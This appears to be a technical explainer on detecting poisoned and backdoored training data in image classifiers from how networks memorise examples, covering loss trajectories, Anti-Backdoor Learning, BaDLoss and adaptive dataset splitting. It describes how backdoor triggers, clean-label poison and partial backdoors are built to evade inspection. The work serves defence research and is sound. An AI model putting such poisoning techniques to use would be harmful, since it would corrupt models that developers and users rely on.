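# Detecting poisoned training data from how a neural network memorises it

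## Data poisoning, and what it means for a network to memorise an example

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Large datasets are vulnerable because developers gather images and text from the open web, often with labels that no one on the team has checked, and can inspect only a small fraction of the data. In one family of defences, the defender therefore records how a neural network learns each example over repeated passes through the data, and flags the examples it learns in an unusual way.

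Some poisoned examples are among the last things a network learns and others are among the first, so it is not obvious what counts as unusual. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

### What the attacker controls, and what the defender controls

The attacker controls a fraction of the training set, called the poisoning rate, which may be 1% or less. The defender controls everything after that, and can choose the network, decide how long to train it, train it several times, and discard examples. The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, what the attacker wants them to achieve, or whether there are any at all. Some defences also assume that the defender has a clean reference set, a small set of examples known to be unpoisoned.

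*Memorization in Deep Learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), separates attacks by what they damage. Indiscriminate poisoning ("untargeted" in the survey) lowers the model's accuracy on everything. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on particular classes or inputs, perhaps on a single photograph. A backdoor attack makes the model give an output the attacker picked whenever an input carries a certain pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. A developer can miss a backdoor because the model can still do well on the usual check, accuracy on ordinary test images.

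Suppose the training set is CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. An attacker takes 500 pictures of dogs, cats and ships, pastes a small yellow square into the corner of each, and changes all 500 labels to "truck". The poisoning rate is 1%, the yellow square is the trigger, and "truck" is the target class. If the attack works, the trained network still classifies ordinary pictures of dogs correctly, but it classifies a dog with a yellow square as a truck. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, and the clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs.

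These 500 pictures are dirty-label poison, since anyone who looked at them would see that the labels are wrong. In clean-label poison, the attacker instead pastes the square only onto pictures that really do show trucks, and leaves the labels alone. An inspector who compares the pictures with their labels will find nothing wrong, but the network may still learn to treat the square as a sign of "truck", particularly if the attacker has also distorted the trucks a little to make their shape a less reliable cue.

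Two refinements make a backdoor harder to spot. In a partial backdoor, the trigger works only on inputs from one source class. For example, a yellow square makes the network classify dogs as trucks but doesn't change how it classifies cats. Cover samples are extra images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, which weakens the visible link between the square and the target class.

### The loss of a single example

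A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network's outputs move closer to the labels in the dataset. The loss measures how far off the network is on one example. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the label written in the dataset. With ten classes, a network that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of about 10%, for a loss of about 2.3. The loss falls to 0.01 if the network gives the recorded label a probability of 99%, and rises to 4.6, much worse than guessing, if it gives that label only 1%.

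The formula uses the recorded label, whether or not it is correct. The defender can therefore compute the loss without knowing any example's true label, which is a large part of its appeal.

One full pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens. If the defender computes the loss of example $i$ at the end of each epoch, the result is that example's loss trajectory. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, write it as

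$$\mathbf{s}_i^t = \big(\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_1),\ \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_2),\ \ldots,\ \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_t)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ its recorded label, $\ell$ the loss, and $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_t$ the weights after each epoch.

Some made-up values illustrate why the loss trajectory might be informative. The loss on a normal picture of a dog might go 1.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, while the loss on a picture of a dog mislabelled "ship" might go 3.1, 4.0, 4.4 and reach 0.3 only around the fiftieth epoch. The second loss can rise at first because the network assigns less probability to "ship" as it gets better at recognising dogs. Eventually the network fits the wrong label anyway. By the end of training the two losses may be nearly equal, so only the record of their earlier values distinguishes the two pictures.

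### A definition of memorisation

It is natural to say that the network has memorised the mislabelled dog. The word is slippery, though, and Wei and colleagues complain that many papers use it as a synonym for learning or fitting. The most widely used precise version comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. For an example $i$, the score is a difference between two probabilities:

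$$\text{mem}(i) = p_{\text{in}}(i) - p_{\text{out}}(i).$$

The first term is the probability that a network trained on the whole dataset predicts the recorded label of example $i$. The second is the same probability when example $i$ is removed from the training data. Both are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. A score near 1 means the network can produce this label only if the example was in the training set. A score near 0 usually means the network can learn the label from the rest of the data.

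Suppose networks trained with the mislabelled dog image classify it as a ship 90% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 5% of the time. The image's memorisation score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

Estimating this score directly from its definition, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, takes on the order of a hundred training runs per example, so a dataset of 50,000 examples needs about five million. Feldman and Zhang reduced this number by training each network on a random 70% of the data and reusing every network for every example. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Any given image was in the training data of roughly 2,800 networks and missing from the other 1,200, and its estimated score is the difference in accuracy on that image between the two groups.

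They also tried a faster version, in which they trained one full network and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 training images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. Most of the memorising apparently happens in the deeper layers, so a defender can't isolate it by retraining only the last layer.

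The 18,099 high-scoring pictures are another reason to be cautious about using these scores to detect poisoning. They made up more than a third of a dataset that nobody had poisoned, and they included unusual but correctly labelled pictures as well as mislabelled ones.

### What defences measure instead

Training thousands of networks to screen one dataset is impractical, so defences use signals from a single training run, or close to it. Wei and colleagues list many of these signals as "proxies" for memorisation. The simplest is the loss per epoch, either as a whole trajectory or summed into one number, $\sum_t \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_t)$. An example that stays hard for a long time has a large sum.

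A closely related measure is how quickly the network learns an example. The defender averages the network's confidence in the recorded label over all epochs, or notes the epoch after which the network always classifies the example correctly. The defender can also look for forgetting events, in which the network classifies an example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. Typical examples tend to have none, while atypical and mislabelled ones switch repeatedly between correct and wrong. In a more elaborate test, the defender trains the network on one part of the data, continues training on another part, and measures how long the network takes to forget each example from the first part. According to the survey, the network forgets mislabelled examples quickly and unusual ones slowly, and never forgets typical ones.

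Loss curvature takes a different kind of measurement. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, nudge the pixels of an image by a tiny random pattern and measure how much the gradient of the loss changes (the gradient being the direction and rate at which the loss responds to each pixel). With $v$ a random pattern of plus and minus ones and $h$ a small step, the quantity is

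$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial\big(L_t(x + hv) - L_t(x)\big)}{\partial x} \right\rVert_2^2,$$

averaged over several patterns and over all epochs $t$. A large value means the loss bends sharply around that image, as one would expect if the network had carved out a special case for it.

Garg and colleagues tested how well curvature stands in for memorisation by computing it in one training run and comparing it with the published Feldman–Zhang scores. The cosine similarity, where 1 would mean that the two lists of scores are proportional, was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. An older method, which measured curvature once at the end of training and along a single specially chosen direction, gave only 0.17 on CIFAR-100. The two methods differ in more than timing, but the result fits the idea that the course of training holds information that the finished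 network has lost. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that similarity over the whole dataset does not guarantee agreement on any one image.

They also ran a test closer to a defender's problem. They gave random wrong labels to a small share of images and checked how well each signal ranked those images above the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn mislabelled image ranks above a randomly drawn clean one (50% is guessing). With 1% of CIFAR-10 mislabelled, curvature scored 97.4%, the forgetting time on a second part of the data 94.5%, and plain learning time 87.3%. On CIFAR-100, the forgetting time did better than curvature, 94.8% to 90.9%. So the signals all find random label errors, but not equally well, and the best one can depend on the dataset.

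These proxies record whether an example was hard or slow to learn, or unstable during training, whereas the leave-one-out score measures whether the network had to train on that particular example to get it right. Feldman and Zhang remark that their definition of memorisation has no direct relation to forgetting events. The proxies and the score agree for a lone mislabelled picture but may not for a backdoor.

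### An exception and a shortcut

One of the 500 pictures with yellow squares shows a dog labelled "truck". Suppose the network calls this picture a truck 99% of the time when all 500 are in the training set. If we remove only this picture and train again, the other 499 still tie the yellow square to "truck", so the network still calls the removed picture a truck about 99% of the time. Its score is therefore close to 0.

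The network has therefore barely memorised this picture by the leave-one-out definition, even though the picture is poisoned and its label is obviously false. The subsampled estimate is also low, since a random 70% of the data still contains around 350 of the poisoned pictures. The backdoor hardly depends on any one of them, so the probability of "truck" would collapse only if the defender removed all 500 together.

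Duplicates in ordinary datasets offer a parallel. Garg and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without weight decay (a common restraint on the size of the weights) and looked at the 100 training images with the highest curvature. Of these, 45 belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels, such as the same chair labelled once as "folding chair" and once as "rocking chair". The network has to treat at least one image in each such pair as an exception. Duplicates with the same label did not show up this way, and Garg and colleagues think the network is unlikely to memorise them. When similar examples share a label, the network does not need to treat them as exceptions, even if the label is wrong.

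(Research on language models often uses "memorise" for text that a model can reproduce word for word. Repetition makes that kind of memorisation more likely, while it pushes the leave-one-out score down.)

The same contrast affects how quickly a network learns an example. Wei and colleagues summarise evidence that, early in training, examples that share a pattern push the weights in a consistent direction, and their pushes add up. Randomly mislabelled examples push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out, so the network learns them late, one at a time. A lone mislabelled dog is an isolated exception of this kind. The 500 pictures with yellow squares share a shortcut and all push towards the same simple rule, so the network may learn them quickly, perhaps faster than it learns what a real truck looks like.

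How quickly a network learns poisoned examples depends on more than the poison. The survey describes an experiment by Li and colleagues, who added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images and varied the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. A network that started with a small learning rate learned the patch immediately, while one that started with a large rate did not learn it until the rate was lowered later in training. A defender who looks only at the first few epochs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same patch depending on the learning rate, which has nothing to do with the attacker.

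The attacker can also affect this. Using fewer poisoned examples or a fainter trigger should make the shared rule weaker and the individual pictures more like exceptions. Cover samples should also slow the learning of the rule, since the square no longer reliably predicts "truck". In a partial backdoor, the network has to learn a combination of features (square and dog) instead of a single one. Clean-label poison has a further advantage over dirty-label poison because the picture's content matches its label, so the loss may show no early difficulty in learning it.

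A defender therefore has to decide which kind of oddity to look for. Discarding the examples the network learns slowest tends to remove exceptions and keep the shortcut, while discarding the fastest tends to do the reverse. Both rules also remove some clean examples, because ordinary data contains very easy and very strange pictures. As of late 2025, Wei and colleagues considered the link between memorisation and poisoning established for crude attacks with wrong labels or noisy inputs, but thought the role of memorisation in more complex attacks was unclear.

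### Where the idea came from

Interest in learning order began with a puzzle about generalisation and had little to do with attackers. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the data. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what random guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, with random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, training accuracy reached 95.20%. A network can therefore fit labels that have nothing to do with the images, so good training accuracy is no evidence that the labels make sense.

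But the networks fitted the two kinds of label differently. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, then fell fast. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) examined this difference in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time or incorrectly nearly every time, so some were reliably easy and others reliably hard. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. From this and related experiments, they concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise noise.

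Their label noise was random, so the network had no pattern to learn and fitted those labels slowly. A backdoor trigger is a simple pattern shared by many examples, so the same finding gives a reason to expect that networks will learn some backdoors quickly.

People working with unreliable labels have used the order in which a network learns examples to find the labels that are likely to be wrong. In small-loss selection, the trainer runs a few epochs, ranks the examples by their current loss, and continues with the low-loss ones on the assumption that their labels are probably correct. The share kept usually follows a schedule, because the ranking becomes less useful once the network starts fitting the wrong labels too. Other methods summarise the whole training run. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) describes Area Under the Margin, which takes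 the network's score for the recorded label, subtracts its highest score for any other label, and sums the difference over training. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) applied the mean and standard deviation of simple training measurements to datasets for the language model RoBERTa, and found that examples that stayed hard to learn were often data errors. More recently, *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) reduced each medical image's loss sequence to six features, including its average level before and after the main drop.

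The method closest to poison detection is MAP-D (Metadata Archaeology via Probe Dynamics), by Siddiqui and colleagues. It compares each example's loss trajectory with those of examples whose nature is already known, rather than assuming that high loss means one particular problem. Without human annotation, Siddiqui and colleagues built sets of these known examples, called probes, with 250 training examples in each category: typical images, atypical images, images with random labels, images of pure random noise with random labels, and images blurred by added noise. They chose the typical and atypical probes using existing scores of how often networks correctly classify an image that is missing from their training data, which is the second term of the leave-one-out definition.

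The probes go into the training set with everything else. For each remaining example, MAP-D finds the 20 probe trajectories closest to its own, measured by Euclidean distance between the lists of losses. If 14 of the 20 belong to randomly labelled probes, MAP-D gives the example a 0.7 probability of being mislabelled. Leaving the probes out of training would make the comparison unreliable, because their losses would diverge from those of examples that the network does train on.

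On ImageNet, the categories separated clearly. The network learned typical examples fastest and randomly labelled ones slowest, and this ranking held throughout training. MAP-D also reportedly matched far more complicated methods at finding and correcting wrong labels. However, it can only assign examples to the categories it was given, and none of these was for backdoored examples. It would have to put a dog with a yellow square and the label "truck" in one of the existing categories. If the network learned the square early, the image's nearest neighbours could easily be typical images.

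## Anti-Backdoor Learning: isolating the examples learned fastest

A year before *Metadata Archaeology*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, built a defence on the assumption that a network learns the suspicious examples first. (This is a different Li from the one who ran the learning-rate experiment.) Their method, ABL, was the first widely used defence of this family. Several later defences borrow its second stage, and researchers often compare new defences with it.

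Beyond detecting poisoned data, ABL aims to produce a network as good as one trained on clean data, even when the training set may be poisoned and no clean reference set is available.

### The observation

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, one at a time. For each attack, they trained a small network and plotted the average loss on the poisoned and clean examples separately. One attack, BadNets, pastes a small fixed patch onto the image, like the yellow square in the earlier example. Blend lays a faint pattern over the whole image, and Dynamic gives each image its own trigger. SIG adds faint stripes to correctly labelled images. Three "feature-space" attacks work on how the network represents an image internally.

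For all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones. The poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs for six of the attacks, but took longer to fall that far for SIG and two of the feature-space attacks. Li and colleagues also repeated BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the loss on the poisoned images fell faster at higher rates.

"Anti-Backdoor Learning" also claims that stronger attacks, those with a higher success rate, are learned faster. The evidence for this is weaker, because eight of the nine attacks tested succeed more than 99% of the time, which leaves little variation in strength to compare. The claim depends heavily on the ninth, a feature-space attack called FC, which succeeds 88.52% of the time and is one of the attacks learned slowly.

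### Why filtering out low losses is not enough

Li and colleagues give two reasons why the obvious defence fails. That defence would be to train for five epochs, throw away the examples with the lowest loss and start again.

First, the curves show averages, and some poisoned examples still have a high loss when the average is low, so isolating low-loss examples can miss them. Trojan (another of the nine attacks) and Dynamic both work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so a defender who removed 98% of 5,000 poisoned images would leave 100 and could still end up with a backdoored model.

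The second is that many clean examples also have a very low loss after about 20 epochs. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues trained normally on data poisoned with BadNets and took the 1% of images with the lowest loss after epoch 20. On CIFAR-10 only 26% of those images were poisoned, when picking at random would have given 10%. The poisoned share was 21% on a small subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

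A poisoned example has a low loss only because the network has already learned the trigger. By the time the defender can identify the example, the backdoor is in the weights, and deleting the example from the dataset does not remove the backdoor.

### Stage one: holding the loss near a threshold

The first stage of ABL stops clean examples from reaching a very low loss. Li and colleagues call the technique local gradient ascent. For the first 20 epochs they replace the usual loss $\ell$ with

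$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell(x,y) - \gamma)\cdot \ell(x,y)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole training set, $\gamma$ is a threshold, and the sign function is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the recorded label.

If an example has a loss of 0.9, the network gives its label a probability of about 41%. Since 0.9 − 0.5 is positive, the example adds 0.9 to the total. Training minimises the total, so it lowers the loss on this example in the usual way.

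If an example has a loss of 0.3, or a probability of about 74%, then 0.3 − 0.5 is negative and the example contributes −0.3 to the total. Training still minimises the total, which now means increasing this example's loss. The weights move in the opposite direction from normal training until the loss is back above 0.5, when the sign flips again. The losses of easy clean pictures therefore stay near the threshold instead of falling towards zero.

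The same formula applies to poisoned examples, so it isn't obvious why their loss should end up below that of clean ones. Li and colleagues say that the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that they escape the constraint. This describes what happens without really explaining it, and the evidence for it is empirical. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, all the isolated images were poisoned on all three datasets, up from 26%. However, these measurements all use BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, one of the easiest cases. A larger threshold widened the gap between poisoned and clean losses, but training became less stable at 1.5.

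The earlier flooding loss, $|\ell - b| + b$, is meant to prevent overfitting by keeping the training loss near a level $b$. For a single example, it has the same gradient as local gradient ascent, so it should work about as well, and it did. ABL was only slightly better against the Blend and Dynamic attacks.

At the end of epoch 20, the defender ranks all the examples by loss and isolates the lowest 1%, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. If the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, at least 4,500 poisoned images remain outside the isolated set. The set is deliberately small because the second stage needs only a small sample that is mostly poisoned.

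### Stage two: unlearning the backdoor

In the second stage, training lowers the loss on the supposedly clean examples and raises it on the isolated ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c}[\ell(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b}[\ell(x,y)].$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_b$ is the isolated set and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_c$ is everything else. GGA stands for global gradient ascent, "global" because the ascent no longer stops at a threshold.

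Suppose 5,000 training pictures have a yellow square and the label "truck", and ABL has isolated 500 of them. These 500 pictures share the square and the label, so the easiest way to increase the loss on all of them is to stop treating the square as a sign of "truck". The other 4,500 rely on the same rule, so unlearning it affects them too. A backdoor usually targets a single class, which Li and colleagues regard as its second weakness, after the speed with which the network learns it.

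In the experiments, ABL followed a less direct schedule than its formulas suggest. After isolating the 500 images, it trained the network for another 60 epochs on the full dataset, including the isolated images, to recover the accuracy lost in stage one. It ran the unlearning only in the last 20 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the rate in stage one on CIFAR-10. So for most of training nothing prevents the network from learning the backdoor, and ABL removes it at the end.

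Unlearning works much better against BadNets than other ways of using the same 500 images. When Li and colleagues discarded the images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Shuffling the images' labels left it at 99.98%, while ABL lowered it to 3.04%. Retraining lowered it to 11.21% when they instead isolated 20% of the data, which is twice the number of poisoned images. Retraining thus requires the defender to isolate nearly all the poisoned images, whereas unlearning can work with a tenth of them.

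### The original results

Li and colleagues added a tenth attack for the main experiments, again with 10% of the data poisoned in most cases. On CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. It lowered the rate from 99.38% to 7.27% across five attacks on GTSRB, and from 99.63% to 6.00% across four on the ImageNet subset. The best of the three older defences they tested left an average success rate of 20.40% on CIFAR-10, even though it had access to 5% of the clean data and ABL had none.

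Some attacks succeeded more often than the averages suggest. Blend still succeeded 16.23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.59% on GTSRB, where two of the older defences did much better. Dynamic succeeded 18.46% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the tenth attack, whose trigger is a mixture of ordinary image features, succeeded 29.81% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate because their triggers merge with the background, and clean images can contain similar patterns.

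Accuracy on ordinary images stayed reasonably high with ABL, averaging 84.76% on CIFAR-10 compared with 83.55% with no defence. The paper calls this almost the same as training on clean data, which is generous, since a network trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 reached 89.12%. The comparison with the undefended networks also slightly favours ABL, because they trained without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images), while ABL used it for its middle 60 epochs. When there was no poison, ABL lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 on each of the other two datasets.

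ABL worked at very different poisoning rates while isolating only 1% of the images. When Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after the defence was 13.36% or less for all six attacks. At 50% poisoning, it ranged from 4.98% for BadNets to 27.28% for Blend. At 70%, ABL failed against two of the four attacks, leaving success rates of 62.28% for Blend and 69.36% for Dynamic. This failure matters little in practice, since nobody should train on a dataset that is mostly poisoned.

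### Does a strong backdoor have to be easy to learn?

Li and colleagues argue that networks learn backdoors quickly in general, not only in the attacks they tested. An attacker wants a high success rate from a small number of altered examples, so the trigger must be easy to learn from little evidence. An attacker who makes it harder to learn must accept a lower success rate or poison more of the data. If this is right, the most dangerous backdoors are also the easiest to detect.

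However, the argument conflates two meanings of "easy". ABL needs the network to learn the trigger before it learns most of the clean data, but the attacker only needs the network to learn it by the end of training. A backdoor learned in epoch 40 works just as well for the attacker as one learned in epoch 2. The evidence since 2021 is mixed on whether networks learn successful backdoors early.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made the broadest check in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences in a common code base. They plotted losses on CIFAR-10 for several attacks, poisoning rates and trigger strengths. In most cases, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and the difference grew with more poison or a stronger trigger. Once the network had memorised a poisoned example, it rarely forgot it, as we would expect if these examples share a simple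 rule.

The exception was BadNets. In some settings the loss on its poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, yet the backdoor worked very well on test images. Wu and colleagues guess that the patch is so small that random cropping during training sometimes cuts it off. The network then sees a dog labelled "truck" with no yellow square, which is just a wrong label, so the loss stays high. They did not test this guess, but it would explain why Li and colleagues, who used no augmentation when they measured the losses, did not see the same effect. An earlier hint came from a 2019 paper by Shen and Sanghavi, which Li and colleagues mention. Shen and Sanghavi studied only simple BadNets attacks and found that networks were *more* accurate on clean examples early in training.

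Partial backdoors are a clearer problem for the argument. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), Gao, Peng and colleagues compared two backdoors on CIFAR-10 that used the same kind of trigger, a white square in the corner. When the square worked on images of every class, the loss on poisoned images was always lower than on clean ones. When it worked only on images from one source class, the two loss curves overlapped and the poisoned one was often higher. The curves show averages, so ABL might still find some of these poisoned images among the 1% with the lowest loss, but not reliably.

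Gao and colleagues also tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger so that very little poison is needed. They poisoned 25 of 50,000 images (0.05%), and the loss on these images stayed higher than on clean ones throughout training. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the BaDLoss paper, reports that for the same attack at the same rate, the loss was higher only until about epoch 10 and lower afterwards. The two groups used different networks, which may explain the difference. In both studies, the network was slow to learn the poison at first, which contradicts the claim that poisoned examples are learned quickly early in training.

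Narcissus poisons only 25 images, which causes ABL a second difficulty however fast the network learns them. ABL always isolates 1% of the data, or 500 images. Even if it caught all 25 poisoned images, 475 of the images it unlearned, or 95%, would be clean.

For a single attack, the poisoning rate can also change whether the network learns poisoned data before or after clean data. Alex and colleagues found that one version of Blend, which mixes faint random noise into the image, was harder to learn than clean data at low rates and easier at high ones. Wu and colleagues found a sharper change when they ran ABL against the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack that adds a patch and a small distortion to images of the target class. All 500 isolated images were poisoned at a 10% poisoning rate, but none were at 5%, so ABL had no poisoned images to unlearn.

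That last result is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which ABL reduced the same attack's success rate to 0% with only 1% of the data poisoned. The networks and code were different. A 10% poisoning rate is also extreme for this attack. Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if the rate refers to the whole dataset, every image of the target class carries the trigger, and isolating 500 poisoned images only requires finding 500 images of that class.

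Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked backdoor training using measures other than loss. They estimated the mutual information between an image and the network's last hidden layer, which is roughly how much the layer's output reveals about the image. They also mapped how the network grouped the images at different points in training. BadNets and Blend images formed a separate cluster early on. Images from WaNet, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the whole picture, were mixed in with clean images at first and separated later. Label-consistent images started out scattered among the clean clusters and gradually merged into the target class.

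Liu and colleagues criticise the original observation for focusing on early training and ignoring differences between attacks. Their results don't refute it directly, because a network can have a low loss on an example without giving it a cluster of its own, and they had to add noise inside their networks to make the measurement meaningful. But it would be surprising if attacks that the network comes to represent at such different points in training all had the same kind of loss curve.

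### The 2025 retest

Alex and colleagues also ran ABL itself, as one of eight existing defences that they compared with their own. They changed the method first. They found the unlearning stage very unstable, so they dropped it, removed the 15% of examples with the lowest loss, and retrained from scratch. (The instability is not too surprising. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a network can keep lowering the second-stage formula by getting the isolated images more and more wrong.)

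The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for each attack on its own. The frequency attack hides its trigger in an image's frequency components.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, modified ABL | GTSRB, no defence | GTSRB, modified ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 92.93 | 92.36 | 90.37 | 1.97 |
| Single pixel | 67.12 | 57.91 | 1.00 | 2.37 |
| Blend, random noise | 99.99 | 99.90 | 98.50 | 98.62 |
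| Blend, dimple pattern | 99.88 | 99.87 | 99.96 | 99.99 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 18.90 | 39.07 | 56.95 | 61.11 |
| Narcissus | 75.60 | 81.59 | not tested | not tested |
| Frequency | 99.97 | 98.68 | 99.67 | 8.62 |
| Average | 79.20 | 81.34 | 74.41 | 45.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the modified ABL did not lower the average attack success rate, which was 81.34% with it and 79.20% without any defence. Even the patch attack succeeded, although the original ABL had reduced the success rate of BadNets, a patch attack, to 3.01% at the same 1% poisoning rate. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average fell only from 74.04% to 70.97%.

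The retest departs from the original method by removing examples and retraining instead of unlearning. Li and colleagues' own comparison showed that removal is much less forgiving, because a few dozen missed images can keep a backdoor working. The retest is therefore weak evidence of how well the original second stage would do when it runs stably, but it does test the ranking. Most of these attacks poisoned about 500 of the CIFAR-10 images, and Alex and colleagues discarded 7,500. If the network had learned the poison first, those 7,500 should have included practically all of it.

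Augmentation may explain part of the failure. On CIFAR-10, Alex and colleagues trained with random crops and flips, except in the first phase of their own defence, so the ranking for ABL probably came from a network trained on cropped images. Li and colleagues had left augmentation out of that stage. On GTSRB, Alex and colleagues used no augmentation, and the modified ABL cut the patch attack's success rate from 90.37% to 1.97%, as expected if Wu and colleagues are right about cropped triggers. However, the patch attack also had twice the poisoning rate on GTSRB, so the comparison isn't clean. Cropping also can't explain why both versions of Blend survived on both datasets, because their triggers cover the whole image.

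Alex and colleagues then put all the attacks into one dataset, as might happen if several attackers targeted the same source of images. With seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 63.87% with the modified ABL and 81.12% with no defence. The modified ABL held Narcissus to 4.99% and the frequency attack to 14.92%, though it had failed to stop either when they were used alone. The patch attack and both kinds of Blend still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Alex and colleagues point out that when several attacks have low losses, the one with the lowest can fill the isolated set, so that the others go undetected.

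They attribute ABL's failures to its reliance on the loss at one fixed point in training, with the number of epochs tuned to the datasets in the original paper. Their own defence, BaDLoss, compares each example's whole loss trajectory with those of known clean examples and treats both unusually fast and unusually slow learning as suspicious. Gao and colleagues discard the early epochs and examine the frequency spectrum of the loss after training has converged. Other methods also split the data by loss but repeat the split during training, so that an example misjudged at epoch 20 can be reclassified later.

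## Adaptive splitting: sorting the data again as training proceeds

ABL sorts the data only once, so it never corrects an early mistake. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptively Splitting Dataset (ASD), a defence intended to fix this by sorting the whole dataset again at every epoch. (This is a different Gao from the one who compared ordinary and partial backdoors.)

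ASD divides the training set into a clean pool of examples that currently look trustworthy and a polluted pool of everything else. The defender must supply ten pictures per class that they know to be clean, which is 100 in total for CIFAR-10.

### Using suspicious pictures without their labels

The network trains on both pools but sees labels only from the clean one. This is semi-supervised learning, and the total loss is

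$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_C} \mathcal{L}_s(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_P} \mathcal{L}_u(x;\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_C$ is the clean pool, $\mathcal{D}_P$ the polluted pool and $\lambda$ a weight. The first term compares the network's predictions with the recorded labels. The second needs no labels. In MixMatch, the semi-supervised method that Gao and colleagues use by default, the network guesses the label of each unlabelled picture and trains towards its own guess.

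The picture of a dog with a yellow square and the label "truck" can still help the network learn what dogs look like. The damage comes from the label, which the network isn't trained on while the picture is in the polluted pool.

ASD takes the lowest losses as a sign of clean data, whereas ABL, which trains on every label, takes them as a sign of poison. They differ because ASD starts with labels the defender trusts. If none of those labels connects the square with "truck", the network recognises the dog in the poisoned picture, gives "truck" a low probability, and so has a high loss on that picture.

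### The three stages

For the first 60 epochs, the clean pool consists of the 100 known pictures and the lowest-loss pictures from each class. The quota grows by ten pictures per class every five epochs, so the pool holds only about 1,200 of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 at the end of this stage. ASD chooses the lowest-loss pictures again each time, so only the 100 known pictures are permanent. The quotas keep the classes balanced, and without them a few easy classes filled the pool and accuracy collapsed.

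From epoch 60 to epoch 90, ASD drops the quotas and puts the half of the dataset with the lowest loss into the clean pool. Keeping the quotas at this stage would force ASD to accept a fixed number of pictures labelled "truck" even if many of them were poisoned. When Gao and colleagues kept the quotas and poisoned 20% of the data with BadNets, the defence failed.

By epoch 90 the network handles most clean pictures well, but some still have a high loss. The loss can't distinguish an oddly posed dog labelled "dog" from a dog with a yellow square labelled "truck" if the network gets both wrong. In the last 30 epochs, ASD therefore measures how fast the loss falls. It copies the network, trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with all the labels, and computes the drop in loss for each example:

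$$\Delta_i = \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) - \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta'),$$

where $\theta$ are the weights of the network and $\theta'$ those of the copy. (In all three stages $\ell$ is symmetric cross-entropy, a variant that widens the gap between clean and poisoned examples.) The half of the dataset with the smallest drop forms the new clean pool, and ASD throws the copy away.

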